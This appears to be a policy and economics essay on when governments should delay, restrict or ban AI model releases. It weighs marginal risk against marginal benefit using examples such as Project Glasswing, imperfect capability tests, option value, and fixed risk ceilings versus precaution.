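At work, people's speed on a task is easier to measure than their final output. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured both for software. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. Coding activity, counted in commits (saved bundles of changes), rose by 40 percent with autocomplete, by 140 percent once developers also used agents that work alongside them, and by 180 percent with agents that work alone. But releases rose by only 30 percent.

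That release figure leaves out the agents that work alone, because they cannot publish releases. The fair comparison is 140 percent more commits with 30 percent more releases, which is still a large gap. Demirer and colleagues attribute it to the fact that people still have to review, test and combine the code. Apple's App Store received about 100,000 new apps in April 2026, compared with between 30,000 and 50,000 a month before 2025's coding agents. Yet total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase on any of the marketplaces the study examined.

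The researchers could not observe software that companies write for their own use, which may be where much of the benefit lies, and they could judge quality only indirectly. Developers may also adopt a tool just when they have a lot to do. To check for this, the researchers looked at people who adopted Docker, a non-AI tool, and found a lasting 23 percent rise in commits, so busy periods could explain some of the effect of AI but not most of it.

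An official who values a model by the amount of code it writes will therefore overestimate its benefit, perhaps by a factor of four or five if releases are the better measure. One result comes closer to the comparison a regulator needs, between a new model and the previous one. Among early adopters of Anthropic's Claude Code, the effect on commits stabilized while Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 were the company's best models, then rose sharply when Opus 4.5 replaced them. Newer models can evidently add a lot over their predecessors, at least in commits.

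### What a delay costs

Suppose a new model adds $12 billion of social value a year compared with having no AI tool at all. If users have nothing else, a 30-day delay costs about $1 billion. If the previous model provides three quarters of the value, the delay costs about $250 million. If the $12 billion already measures the improvement over the previous model, officials should not deduct that model's value again, and the delay costs the full $1 billion.

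A delay of this length is plausible. *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* (Albergotti, 2026) describes an executive order under which developers could voluntarily give the US government access to certain models for up to 30 days before a broader release to trusted partners. The delay causes no loss on days when the developer would have been testing the model anyway.

If every new model is delayed by 30 days, users are always 30 days behind. During each delay they can still use the previous model, so they lose only the added benefit of the new one. If better models raise the yearly benefit of AI by $12 billion every year, being permanently 30 days behind costs about $1 billion a year.

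The share of the benefit lost to a delay depends on the kind of work. Someone who uses a model every day to answer customers' letters loses the whole month's benefit, while a company that wants to rewrite an old billing system gets the same system a month later. If the whole $12 billion came from one-off jobs like the billing system, a month's delay would cost about $50 million at an interest rate of 5 percent, plus the cost of any problems with the old systems in the meantime.

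A permanent ban on a model costs its full benefit each year until someone else supplies an equally good one. If the benefit is $12 billion a year and a rival catches up after six months, the ban costs $6 billion, or $1.5 billion if the previous model provides three quarters of the value. The rival's model also brings back the risk, so the ban has little cost or effect if this happens quickly.

Users lose more when a model is withdrawn than when its release is delayed by the same number of days, because they have built their work around it. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were unavailable from 12 June to 1 July 2026. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to disable both models abruptly, though customers kept access to all its other models. If a model is worth $12 billion a year, losing it for 19 days means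 losing about $625 million in value without a fallback, or $156 million with a fallback that provides three quarters of the value. Neither figure includes the cost of interrupted work, which a few days' notice would have reduced.

### When the dangerous ability is also the useful one

In cybersecurity, a model's benefit and risk often come from the same ability. An attacker has to find a flaw in a program and write code that exploits it. A defender also has to find the flaw before repairing it, and often writes an exploit to prove that the flaw is real. When a model scores higher on such tasks, its marginal risk and marginal benefit can therefore rise together.

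An attacker needs only a working exploit, whereas a defender has to write a repair, test it and get users to install it. Who gets the model first can therefore matter as much as how good it is. For example, a body of software might have 1,000 flaws that only a new model can find. Suppose defenders with the model repair 100 a month, and attackers with the model exploit 1 percent of the remaining flaws each month. In their first ten months with the model, attackers exploit about 55 flaws if both sides get it at the same time, but about 21 if defenders get it four months earlier. If defenders can repair only 10 a month, the same head start reduces the number only from about 96 to 92.

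Anthropic's Project Glasswing is an attempt at such a head start. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that it would work with organisations such as Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation to secure critical software using Claude Mythos Preview, which it had not released to the public. Quartz (2026) reported a commitment of up to $100 million in usage credits. About 50 partners took part at first. In June, after the White House had opposed an earlier expansion, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations.

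Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), claims that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with the older Claude Opus 4.6. This is a rare measurement of a model's benefit over the previous one, though the Firefox versions differ and Mozilla may have searched harder the second time.

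Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, checked 1,752 of those 6,202 and confirmed that about 91 percent were real and 62 percent deserved the rating. By then Anthropic had reported 530 high or critical flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had repaired 75. Some maintainers, many of them volunteers, asked the company to slow down.

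Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of repairs: most of the usual 90-day period for fixing a reported flaw remained, some repairs go unannounced, and the new reports were adding to an already overloaded system. By autumn, the first reason no longer applied to those 530 reports. The security company VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found that Anthropic's public ledger showed 37,966 findings but only 217 repairs on 2 November. The ledger had gained almost 12,000 findings and 15 repairs since early September.

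The programme's benefit is larger than the 217 repairs in the ledger. Mozilla alone made 271, so the ledger must leave out much of what partners fixed in their own code. VulnCheck traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of software flaws to Anthropic, which suggests that the ledger also misses some open-source repairs. VulnCheck found evidence of exploitation for only two of those 442, and takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. But exploitation would also be rare if defenders had repaired the flaws in time.

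The quality of the reports also varies. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), the maintainer of the data-transfer program curl examined 34 of them and concluded that 19 described no vulnerability and six described minor ones. That is a single project, but each false report takes time a volunteer could have spent on a repair.

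For open-source software, Glasswing looks more like the example with 10 repairs a month than the one with 100. Extending the head start would help less than paying people to check reports and write repairs. Some of this work doesn't need the restricted model. Anthropic says companies used the publicly available Opus 4.7 to repair more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mainly because they were fixing their own code and did not depend on volunteers. The marginal benefit of Mythos Preview to defenders is only what they could not have achieved with publicly available models.

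### Whose benefits count?

Many of the people who lose access to an American model are not American. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2025) estimated that AI wrote 29 percent of new Python functions in the United States, which it called a modest and shrinking lead over other countries. The June 2026 order targeted only foreign nationals, including some of Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company suspended access for everyone because it could not reliably check nationality in real time.

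A government may count only effects on its own citizens, but it has to do so for both risk and benefit. If an attack on a foreign hospital counts as harm, so does that hospital's loss of a tool for finding its own security flaws. Benefits abroad also reach the government's own citizens. Glasswing found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use, and the fix protects the owners of those devices regardless of where the engineer who wrote it lives.

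Small firms rarely get into early-access programmes, and Glasswing's named partners were mostly very large companies. The blogger thezvi, in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, supports advance review of the most capable models in principle but expects it to slow the spread of benefits and favour well-connected companies. Part of what an insider gains may come at the expense of competitors. If one bank wins customers from another because it had a better model for three months, its profits rise but society gains little. Small firms do benefit when large ones fix software that everybody uses, provided the small firms install the fixes.

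Future patients are the easiest group to overlook, because nobody can ask them how much they would pay for faster research and they will probably never know that a restriction affected them. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked and sent those users to a less capable model. It expected this to frustrate legitimate researchers but accepted that because misuse could be catastrophic. If the lost capability delays a treatment that would save 12,000 lives a year by one month, about 1,000 more people die. If promising treatments already have to wait for clinical trials, losing a month in the laboratory may make no difference.

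Those who benefit and those who bear the risk may also be different people. Suppose 100 million users each gain $20 a year from a model, or $2 billion in total. Suppose the model also adds a 1 percent yearly chance of an attack that does $50 billion of damage to hospitals and their patients. The expected harm is $500 million a year, so release has a net benefit. Many economists would call this an improvement because the users could compensate the patients and still be better off. But unless someone makes the users do so, the patients bear the risk without compensation.

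A levy of $5 a user would cover the expected harm. But it would take 100 years to collect $50 billion, so the state or a very large insurer would have to guarantee the money. No payment compensates a patient who has died, either. Officials could instead reduce the risk to patients, for example by giving hospitals' software suppliers the model first and delaying general release until the suppliers have installed the repairs. Users would then share the burden by waiting longer for the model.

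### Do officials undercount the benefits?

There is a good argument that dangerous-capability evaluations lead governments to undercount benefits. Evaluators looking for dangerous capabilities record how often a model breaks into a network, but seldom how much faster it helps someone secure one. An official who receives only their report sees a detailed estimate of the risk and no estimate of the benefit. Some benefits are also hard to quantify. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) argued that the possible harms of releasing a model must be weighed against the broader, independent scrutiny that release allows and that closed-door testing cannot replicate. That scrutiny has no market price, and a survey of chatbot users would not measure it.

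Developers have a strong reason to publicise a model's benefits, because they lose money while it is off the market. They also have the usage data and satisfied customers to show that it is useful, so officials are likely to know this. Nobody has a comparable commercial interest in publicising the risk.

But publicity rarely includes the number officials need, which is how much a model adds over the previous one. Developers tend to announce everything customers achieved with a model, including what they could have achieved with its predecessor, and have little reason to dwell on the failures. Glasswing's count of 10,000 flaws is this kind of total. Anthropic was open about how few of its open-source reports had led to repairs, but its update gave no estimate of how many of the 10,000 flaws an older model would have found.

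Evaluators could measure part of the benefit with modest extra work, because they already have the model and the test systems. After measuring how many flaws the model can exploit, they could give it to one team of defenders and its predecessor to a similar team, then count the flaws each team correctly repairs in a week. Officials would then have a risk figure and a benefit figure for the same ability, both measured against the same older model.

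## At what point does the comparison favour intervention?

Officials can tell whether society would be better off without a model by measuring its marginal risk and marginal benefit against the same baseline. But most government actions remove only part of the risk and part of the benefit, so officials also need to know how much of each a given action would remove.

Call the marginal risk *R* and the marginal benefit *B*. An intervention removes a share *a* of the risk and a share *b* of the benefit, and costs *c* to run, including inspectors' salaries and the developer's paperwork. It averts harm worth *aR* and gives up *bB* + *c*, so it is worth making if

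*aR* > *bB* + *c*.

If several interventions pass, the best is the one with the largest difference, *aR* − *bB* − *c*.

Leakage lowers *a*, because attackers can switch to another model. If a share *ℓ* of the averted risk returns this way, the intervention removes only *a*(1 − *ℓ*) of the risk. With leakage of 45 percent, an order that would otherwise stop 90 percent of the harm stops about half. Legitimate users may switch too, which lowers *b*, though perhaps by less, because a hospital may need months to approve a new supplier while a criminal can download another model and use it the same day.

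*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) proposes nearly the same rule as a product of two ratios. The Value Ratio is the total harm from misuse divided by the total value of legitimate use, or *R*/*B*. The Targetedness Ratio is an intervention's effect on misuse divided by its effect on legitimate use, or *a*/*b*, although one sentence in the paper defines it as the inverse. The product is greater than 1 when *aR* is greater than *bB*. The formula leaves out the running cost, and it can't show which intervention is best. A measure that blocks one fraudster and nobody else has an infinite Targetedness Ratio but may prevent very little harm.

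Even a poor filter can pass this test. Anderljung and Hazell mention an OpenAI tool for recognising AI-written text, which had a true positive rate of 26 percent and a false positive rate of 9 percent. They thought it might not be targeted enough. A misuse filter with the same error rates that blocked everything it flagged would have *a* = 0.26 and *b* = 0.09. Ignoring running costs, it would be worth having whenever the risk is more than about 35 percent of the benefit.

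Their case studies show how much *a* and *b* depend on the kind of misuse. In 2021, two researchers set MegaSyn, a drug-discovery program, to look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. It listed over 40,000 toxins after a few hours on a 2015 MacBook. If such a program ran only on its owner's servers, a filter could withhold the most toxic molecules and grant exceptions to researchers working on antidotes. Few other users would need those molecules, so *a* would be much larger than *b*. With phishing emails, *a* and *b* are closer, because a filter can't easily distinguish a fraudulent message from a marketing email.

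When an intervention removes equal shares of risk and benefit (*a* = *b*), as a complete ban without leakage does, and its running costs are negligible, the rule reduces to *R* > *B*. The slogan "act when marginal risk outweighs marginal benefit" is therefore correct in such cases.

### Two meanings of "marginal"

NTIA used "marginal" to mean the difference that one model makes. Economists usually use the word to mean the effect of one more unit of something, here one more unit of strictness. An economist told that a government should act until marginal risk equals marginal benefit will take this to mean that officials should keep tightening restrictions as long as the harm prevented by each further step outweighs the benefits lost.

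Both meanings are useful, but they give different trigger points. In the following invented example, a model has a marginal benefit of $100 million a year, and officials can choose among three measures.

| Measure | Risk removed | Benefit removed | Running cost | Net gain if risk is $40 million | Net gain if risk is $120 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters and identity checks | 60% | 5% | $4 million | $15 million | $63 million |
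| Vetted users only | 90% | 40% | $3 million | −$7 million | $65 million |
| Ban | 100% | 100% | $1 million | −$61 million | $19 million |

If the risk is $40 million, the benefit is two and a half times as large, so an official who follows the slogan leaves the model alone and forgoes the $15 million that filters would gain. If the risk is $120 million, it exceeds the benefit, so the official acts. If they take the slogan to mean a ban, they gain $19 million, whereas limiting access to vetted users would gain $65 million.

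An economist would start with the mildest measure and ask what each further step adds. Filters remove 60 percent of the risk and cost $9 million in lost benefit and running expenses, so they are worthwhile once the risk exceeds $15 million. Restricting access to vetted users removes another 30 percent of the risk and costs another $34 million, so that step is worthwhile above about $113 million. A ban removes the last 10 percent and costs another $58 million, so it is worthwhile only above $580 million. An official who compared the ban with doing nothing would impose it once the risk reached $101 million.

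If officials can vary strictness smoothly, for instance by changing how toxic a molecule must be before a filter withholds it, the best setting *s* satisfies *a*′(*s*)*R* = *b*′(*s*)*B* + *c*′(*s*). At that setting, a slight increase in strictness would avert as much harm as it costs. This rule works when each increase averts less harm for its cost than the one before. If a measure needs an expensive identity system before it can avert any harm, the early steps fail this test even though the whole package would pass, so officials should also compare complete packages.

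Leakage can change which measure is best. If 45 percent of the averted risk returns and legitimate users don't switch, the gains in the last column fall to about $31 million for filters and $16 million for vetted access, and the ban loses $35 million. Leakage hurts strict measures most because they give up more benefit for equally leaky protection.

Ziosi and colleagues object that cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to safety-critical and highly uncertain settings, to public goods, and to harms nobody can quantify. One alternative they describe is Robust Decision Making, a method from climate and disaster planning in which analysts test each option against many possible futures. The break-even figures can be used similarly. Officials who disagree about whether the risk is $40 million or $120 million can still agree on filters, since both figures are well above $15 million. They need to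 settle the dispute only before limiting access to vetted users. The values of *a* and *b* still involve guesswork, but officials can vary them in the same way and see whether the decision changes.

### When the test can be wrong

Officials don't observe *R* directly, and the evaluation they rely on is sometimes wrong. Suppose that 10 percent of new models of a certain kind are dangerous, and that a test catches 80 percent of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 10 percent of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, the test flags 80 of the 100 dangerous ones and 90 of the 900 safe ones. So 80 of the 170 flagged models (47 percent) are dangerous, compared with 20 of the 830 cleared models (2.4 percent).

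This is an application of Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence:

P(dangerous | flagged) = (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.47.

The test classifies most safe models and most dangerous models correctly, but safe models outnumber dangerous ones nine to one, so more than half of the models it flags are safe.

Suppose that delaying a model's release costs $10 million and averts $50 million of harm if the model is dangerous. The delay is worthwhile if the probability of danger is above 20 percent. At the starting probability of 10 percent, it has an expected loss of $5 million, so officials without a test should allow the release. A positive result raises the probability to 47 percent, which justifies the delay, while a negative result leaves it far below 20 percent, so the release should go ahead.

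Delaying the 170 flagged models forgoes 170 units of benefit and averts 400 units of harm, a net gain of 230. Delaying all 1,000 models would produce a net loss of 500 units, and a perfect test would produce a net gain of 400. The test is therefore worth up to 0.23 units to officials for each of the 1,000 models tested.

The same test result can justify different decisions for different kinds of model. If 2 percent of models of a given kind are dangerous, a positive result raises the probability that a model is dangerous to only 14 percent, which is not enough to justify a delay. If 60 percent are dangerous, a model that passes the test still has a 25 percent chance of being dangerous, so officials should delay it anyway. The test can change the decision only if the probability before testing is between about 3 and 53 percent.

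Doctors face the same problem when they decide whether to order a diagnostic test. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two cut-offs from the reliability and risks of the test and the benefits and risks of the treatment. Below the "testing" threshold the doctor neither tests nor treats, above the "test-treatment" threshold the doctor treats without testing, and between the two the doctor tests. If testing an AI model causes a loss of 0.05 units, the range in which testing is worthwhile narrows to between 4.5 and 50 percent.

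A government that intervenes when a model reaches a particular test score assumes something about how common dangerous models are. A score chosen when few models could carry out a serious cyberattack will be too lenient once many can. Officials would then have to revise it, even if the test and the costs stayed the same.

### What a miss and a false alarm cost

The 20 percent cut-off follows from the costs of the two possible mistakes. A false alarm, in which officials restrict a safe model, costs *F*. A miss, in which they fail to act on a dangerous one, costs *M* more than acting would have cost. If the probability of danger is *p*, acting is better when *pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*, or

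*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

In the example, *F* is 1 and *M* is 4, because acting on a dangerous model averts five units of harm but costs one. An official who ignores that cost and sets *M* at 5 gets a cut-off of 17 percent and will delay some models that should go ahead.

Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) give the medical version of this formula in *The threshold model revisited*, crediting it to Pauker and Kassirer. A doctor should treat when the probability of disease is above 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and *H* is the net harm of treating a healthy one. With *B* = 4 and *H* = 1, the threshold is again 20 percent.

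They also warn against double counting. The formula assumes that the probability of disease and the consequences are independent. If doctors define a disease by the event that treatment is supposed to prevent, such as another blood clot, they can count that event in both the probability and the consequences.

An official can make the same error with the word "dangerous", which may mean that a model can break into a defended bank or that somebody will use it to do so. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the model has the ability and, if it does, a 10 percent chance that someone uses it for an attack. The chance of an attack is then 5 percent. If the official calls this the probability of danger, and then divides the damage by ten because most models with the ability are never misused, the estimated risk will be a tenth of its true size.

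If repeated tests leave no real doubt that a model has the ability, officials can follow Djulbegovic and colleagues by setting the probability of the ability to 1 and applying the cut-off to the expected outcome. In medicine, a patient should be treated if the risk without treatment exceeds the treatment's harm divided by the share of the risk it removes. For an AI model, that means acting if *R* > (*bB* + *c*)/*a*, which is the original rule rearranged. Better capability tests don't help much at this point, so officials need to learn who would use the model and how well their targets can resist.

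The costs also depend on values. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a weight for how much a patient minds the harm of treatment relative to the harm of disease. If a government counts a unit of lost benefit as half as bad as a unit of damage from attacks, the cut-off drops from 20 to 10 percent. Two officials with the same evidence may therefore disagree about a delay because they use different weights. If the government publishes its weights, a developer can at least predict which way it will decide.

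A strict form of the precautionary principle amounts to setting the cost of a false alarm in the formula at zero. Under this form, which Winter and Bullock (2026) describe in *Radical Optionality*, nobody may do anything that might endanger the public until they have shown that it is safe. Winter and Bullock reject it because regulation can do more harm than the risk it addresses. They note that the European Union's version does count the costs of regulating.

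How sensitive the test should be also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If evaluators flag models at a lower score, they might catch 90 percent of the dangerous ones but wrongly flag 20 percent of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, they would catch 10 more dangerous ones, which prevents 40 units of harm, but delay 90 more safe ones, which causes 90, so the change isn't worthwhile. If missing a dangerous model did 20 units of harm instead of 4, catching the extra 10 would prevent 200 units and the lower score would be better. The right score for flagging a model could therefore be much lower on a test of biological weapons than on a test of phishing.

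### Waiting when nobody can undo a release

Instead of deciding on the evidence they have, officials can wait for more, which matters most when one of the choices is permanent. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, analysed this problem for the development of wild land. People can't restore the land once they build on it, but if they leave it alone, they can still build later. Leaving it alone therefore has extra value, because people may learn in the meantime how much the wilderness is worth. Henry published a similar argument the same year. The OECD defines this "quasi-option value" as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision.

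Publishing a model's weights is a similar decision, since a developer can publish them later but can't take them back. Suppose a developer wants to publish a model that has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous. Users would gain one unit of benefit in the first six months and nine units after that. If the model is dangerous, the published copies will eventually do 40 units of harm, whether the developer publishes now or in six months.

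| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 10 − 0.1 × 40 | 6 |
| Wait six months, learn nothing, then publish | 9 − 0.1 × 40 | 5 |
| Wait, then publish if the test above clears the model | 0.83 × 9 − 0.02 × 40 | 6.7 |
| Wait, then publish if the model is certainly safe | 0.9 × 9 | 8.1 |

The benefit of publishing now is 10 units and the expected harm is 4, so publishing at once is the right choice under the slogan. But waiting is better if officials use the time for the imperfect test, and much better if they can find out for certain. If they learn nothing, the delay wastes one unit. A government that justifies a delay by its option value should therefore say what it expects to learn, and by when.

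In *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, Traeger (2014) distinguishes two easily confused measures. The quasi-option value is the value of learning, given that one waits. If waiting brings certain knowledge, that is 8.1 − 5 = 3.1 units. The Dixit–Pindyck option value is the net value of waiting with the prospect of learning, here 8.1 − 6 = 2.1 units. Officials who use 3.1 to argue for delay leave out the unit of benefit that users lose in the meantime.

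A closed model is different because the developer can withdraw it. Suppose the developer releases it now, learns after six months whether it is dangerous, and withdraws it if so. If a dangerous model does six units of harm in that time, the expected value is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (1 − 6) = 8.5. This is better than waiting for certain knowledge, but waiting becomes better once the harm from those six months exceeds 10 units. That could easily happen with a biological weapon, since withdrawing the model doesn't end an epidemic.

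*The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments can lose the option of restraint even earlier, when a developer trains a catastrophically dangerous model, because it is prohibitively difficult to verify that every copy has been deleted. Training may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, but a few can run the finished model, so controlling its use is much harder than controlling its training. This is a good reason to test unfinished versions of models that could be catastrophic. It doesn't justify treating every training run as irreversible, because most models would do limited harm even if someone kept a copy.

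There are two good replies to the argument for waiting. One is that people often learn about a technology by using it, which was among NTIA's reasons for not restricting open weights in 2024. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model both learning by doing, which risks irreversibly scaling up a dangerous technology, and learning by waiting, which delays its benefits. They point out that earlier models of regulation included only one of them. In the table above, all the information comes from waiting. If outside researchers would find the danger only by studying published weights, the row in which officials learn nothing would be more accurate.

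Staged access lets vetted users find problems while the weights stay on the developer's servers. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) argues similarly that a limited pilot lets a company adopting AI learn without committing to a system that may soon be out of date, but is worthwhile only if it improves the later decision. The paper also cites the requirements for a real option: a credible right to choose later, a limit on the losses, and a meaningful decision at the end. For staged access, this means that the government must be able to stop the wider release, the vetted group must be small enough to limit the harm, and somebody must review the results, since otherwise officials have only postponed the public release.

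The other reply is that delay can also be irreversible. The OECD notes that investment and policy costs may be impossible to recover, for example when a company has bought equipment with only one use. A small company may go bankrupt while it waits for permission to publish, and a patient may die before a treatment arrives. In the example, a 10 percent chance that the delay permanently ends the project reduces the value of waiting for the imperfect test from 6.7 to 6.0, so waiting no longer has an advantage. If the test gave certain knowledge, waiting would still be worth 7.3.

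Irreversibility usually, but not always, favours delaying the release of open weights, because publication reaches everyone at once and a delay of a few months loses only part of the benefit. The strength of the case depends on how much officials can learn during the delay and how many projects would survive it. NTIA's requirement that risks outweigh benefits "substantially" sets the margin in favour of publication. If a model may be dangerous and officials can test it soon, the calculation supports setting the margin in favour of a short wait instead.

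The American government seems to have its review priorities backwards. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) writes that the voluntary review apparently excludes open-weight models, both the Chinese ones that American companies use widely and American ones such as Meta's. Officials can't easily stop a Chinese developer from publishing a model's weights, but they could still ask American developers for a test before publication.

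### Why milder actions should have lower triggers

An action that does less harm when it turns out to be unnecessary takes less evidence to justify. In the example, a delay does one unit of harm and averts five if the model is dangerous. Suppose officials could instead impose a long restriction, which does four units of harm in total and averts ten if the model is dangerous. The restriction is better than doing nothing if the probability that the model is dangerous is above 40 percent. But officials can also choose the delay. The restriction does three more units of harm than the delay and averts five more, so it is better than the delay only if that probability is above 60 percent.

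Officials let the model go ahead if the probability is below 20 percent, delay it and test again if it is between 20 and 60 percent, and impose the long restriction if it is above 60 percent. A positive first test raises the probability to 47 percent, where the delay has an expected gain of 1.4 units and the long restriction 0.7. Officials who compared the long restriction only with doing nothing would have chosen it, and would have gained half as much as they could have from the delay.

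During the delay, evaluators run a second test with the same error rates. If its mistakes are independent of the first test's, it flags 73 of the 170 delayed models, of which 64, or 88 percent, are dangerous. That is well above the trigger for the long restriction. The second test clears the other 97, of which 16, or 16 percent, are dangerous, so officials can release them. Only 9 safe models face the long restriction, compared with 90 if officials had imposed it after the first test, but the 16 dangerous models that the second test missed are released after the delay.

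The ladder works only if the second test provides new information. Repeating the first test, with the same blind spots, would mostly produce the same result and hardly change the probability. A different team could use other tasks, or test the model against a defended network instead of an undefended one.

A mild action doesn't always belong on the ladder. A warning to users might cost half a unit and avert only 0.6 units of harm if the model is dangerous, so it is worth issuing only when the probability of danger exceeds 83 percent. At that probability, officials should already have imposed a longer restriction. To build the ladder, officials should work out the extra cost and extra harm averted at each step, and skip any action that needs stronger evidence than a more severe action that does more good.

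Requests for information should usually have the lowest threshold. If a mandatory report imposes a burden of 0.05 units and gives officials enough time to avert one unit of harm when the model is dangerous, the expected benefit exceeds the burden at any probability of danger above 5 percent. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) applies this principle to a possible government-run programme to build very powerful AI. It recommends a significant buffer between the capabilities that staff must report and those that would pause development or deployment, with very cautious reporting levels until the project has specified its thresholds better.

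The buffer between the level that triggers a report and the level that is intolerable should depend on how late tests detect a capability. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models danger on a single scale, where the highest level detected so far is a lower bound because tests may miss something. If the tests have a constant sensitivity *r* and a model is a distance *d* above a threshold, the probability that no test has yet detected the crossing is *e*^(−*rd*). With *r* = 2, this is 37 percent at half a unit above the threshold and 5 percent at 1.5 units. Officials who want a 95 percent chance of a report before a model reaches an intolerable level should therefore set the reporting level 1.5 units lower. Tests twice as sensitive would halve the buffer.

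This model assumes that tests can miss a danger but never exaggerate one, so it leaves out false alarms. That is acceptable for setting a reporting threshold, because an unnecessary report does little harm, but it would be a serious omission in setting the trigger for a ban.

Winter and Bullock want governments to avoid restrictive rules for now and spend heavily on the lowest steps: hiring experts, collecting information and creating flexible legal powers. They argue that this work takes years and would burden companies very little, so it is worth doing even if most of it turns out unnecessary. This makes sense for closed models, which a well-prepared government can restrict later. For open weights, preparation is useful only if officials are willing to use those powers before the weights are published.

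They also warn that regulations tend to stay in place longer than people expect. Suppose there is a 25 percent chance that a delay turns into the long restriction, whether or not the model is dangerous. The expected cost rises from 1 to 1.75 units and the harm averted from 5 to 6.25, so the cut-off rises from 20 to 28 percent. If officials set an exit criterion that reliably ends the delay, they can justify starting it on weaker evidence.

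## Why this trigger point and not a fixed ceiling on risk?

A government that compares marginal risk with marginal benefit will accept more risk from a more valuable model. Suppose officials put the harm from a pandemic that kills a million people at $10 trillion, and they can only release a model or ban it, with no leakage. If the model brings $1 billion of benefit a year, they would accept it adding up to a 1 in 10,000 chance of such a pandemic each year. At $12 billion, the limit rises to about 1 in 800, and at $1 trillion, to 1 in 10. A fixed ceiling would be the same in all three cases.

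Whether governments should weigh marginal risk against marginal benefit or set a fixed ceiling on risk depends on what justifies restricting a model. The four main justifications do not all support the same trigger point.

### Net benefit to society

The case for comparing harms and benefits assumes that governments should choose the policy with the best expected results for society as a whole, that officials can express harms and benefits on one scale, usually money, and that their estimates are accurate enough to show which is larger. If so, governments should restrict a model when the harm averted exceeds the benefit lost plus the restriction's running costs. The UK government's *Managing risks to the public* justifies such analysis on the practical ground that society has limited resources and competing demands on them. For example, money spent on preventing a small AI risk can't be spent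 on preventing a larger risk on the roads.

The main objection is that a pure comparison of marginal risk and marginal benefit puts no upper bound on risk. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, raises this objection in its 2001 guide *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* because it believes that society regards some risks as unacceptable when the harm is too likely or too extreme.

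A defender of comparison can reply that a ceiling sometimes causes more deaths than it prevents. Suppose a model would save 50,000 lives a year by speeding up medical research, but would add a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of the pandemic. The expected death toll is 1,000 a year, so a ceiling of 1 in 10,000 would forbid a model that saves a net 49,000 lives a year. If the estimates of lives saved and added risk are both right, the ban is hard to defend. But the third premise is the weakest, because officials would have little evidence for either estimate, and the figure of 50,000 would probably come from the company that wants to release the model.

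### A ceiling that no benefit can buy off

The argument for a fixed ceiling is that everyone has a right to a certain level of protection, which benefits to other people do not cancel. An activity that exposes someone to more risk than that level allows violates this right, so the government must make the activity safer or stop it, however large its benefits. HSE calls this an equity-based criterion.

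The level of a fixed ceiling is hard to explain. A ceiling of zero would ban electricity, which kills some people every year. Any higher ceiling seems to depend on how much people value the activities it permits, so it appears to rest on an earlier comparison of risks and benefits. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) derived its limits from the activities that are hardest to control. It also warns that officials who apply a fixed limit often rely on worst-case scenarios, which overstates the risk and leads to disproportionate costs.

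These are good reasons to set a ceiling carefully, but they don't make it unnecessary. A speed limit takes the value of fast travel into account, but a driver can't raise it because they have an important meeting. A ceiling on AI risk would similarly prevent each developer from arguing for a higher limit with a new estimate of how useful its model is.

### Precaution when nobody knows the probabilities

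Precaution applies when officials can't estimate the risks and benefits they need to compare. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended a narrow version based on John Rawls's conditions for choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome. The conditions are that people have no reliable probabilities, care little about what they could gain beyond what the cautious option secures, and would risk outcomes they could hardly accept if they chose another option. Gardiner adds that these outcomes must be realistic, since otherwise any imagined disaster could justify a ban.

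A short delay for a model that might help build a biological weapon could meet these conditions. Nobody knows how many groups would try to build one, users lose only a few months of improvement over the previous model, and release could lead to an epidemic. A permanent ban fits less well because giving up decades of medical progress would be a large loss.

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid every option, including regulation, because every option carries some risk. For example, withholding a model may leave a hospital's software unrepaired. Gardiner's version avoids this contradiction because it applies only when the cautious option is tolerable. It therefore offers no guidance when both release and restriction could lead to a catastrophe.

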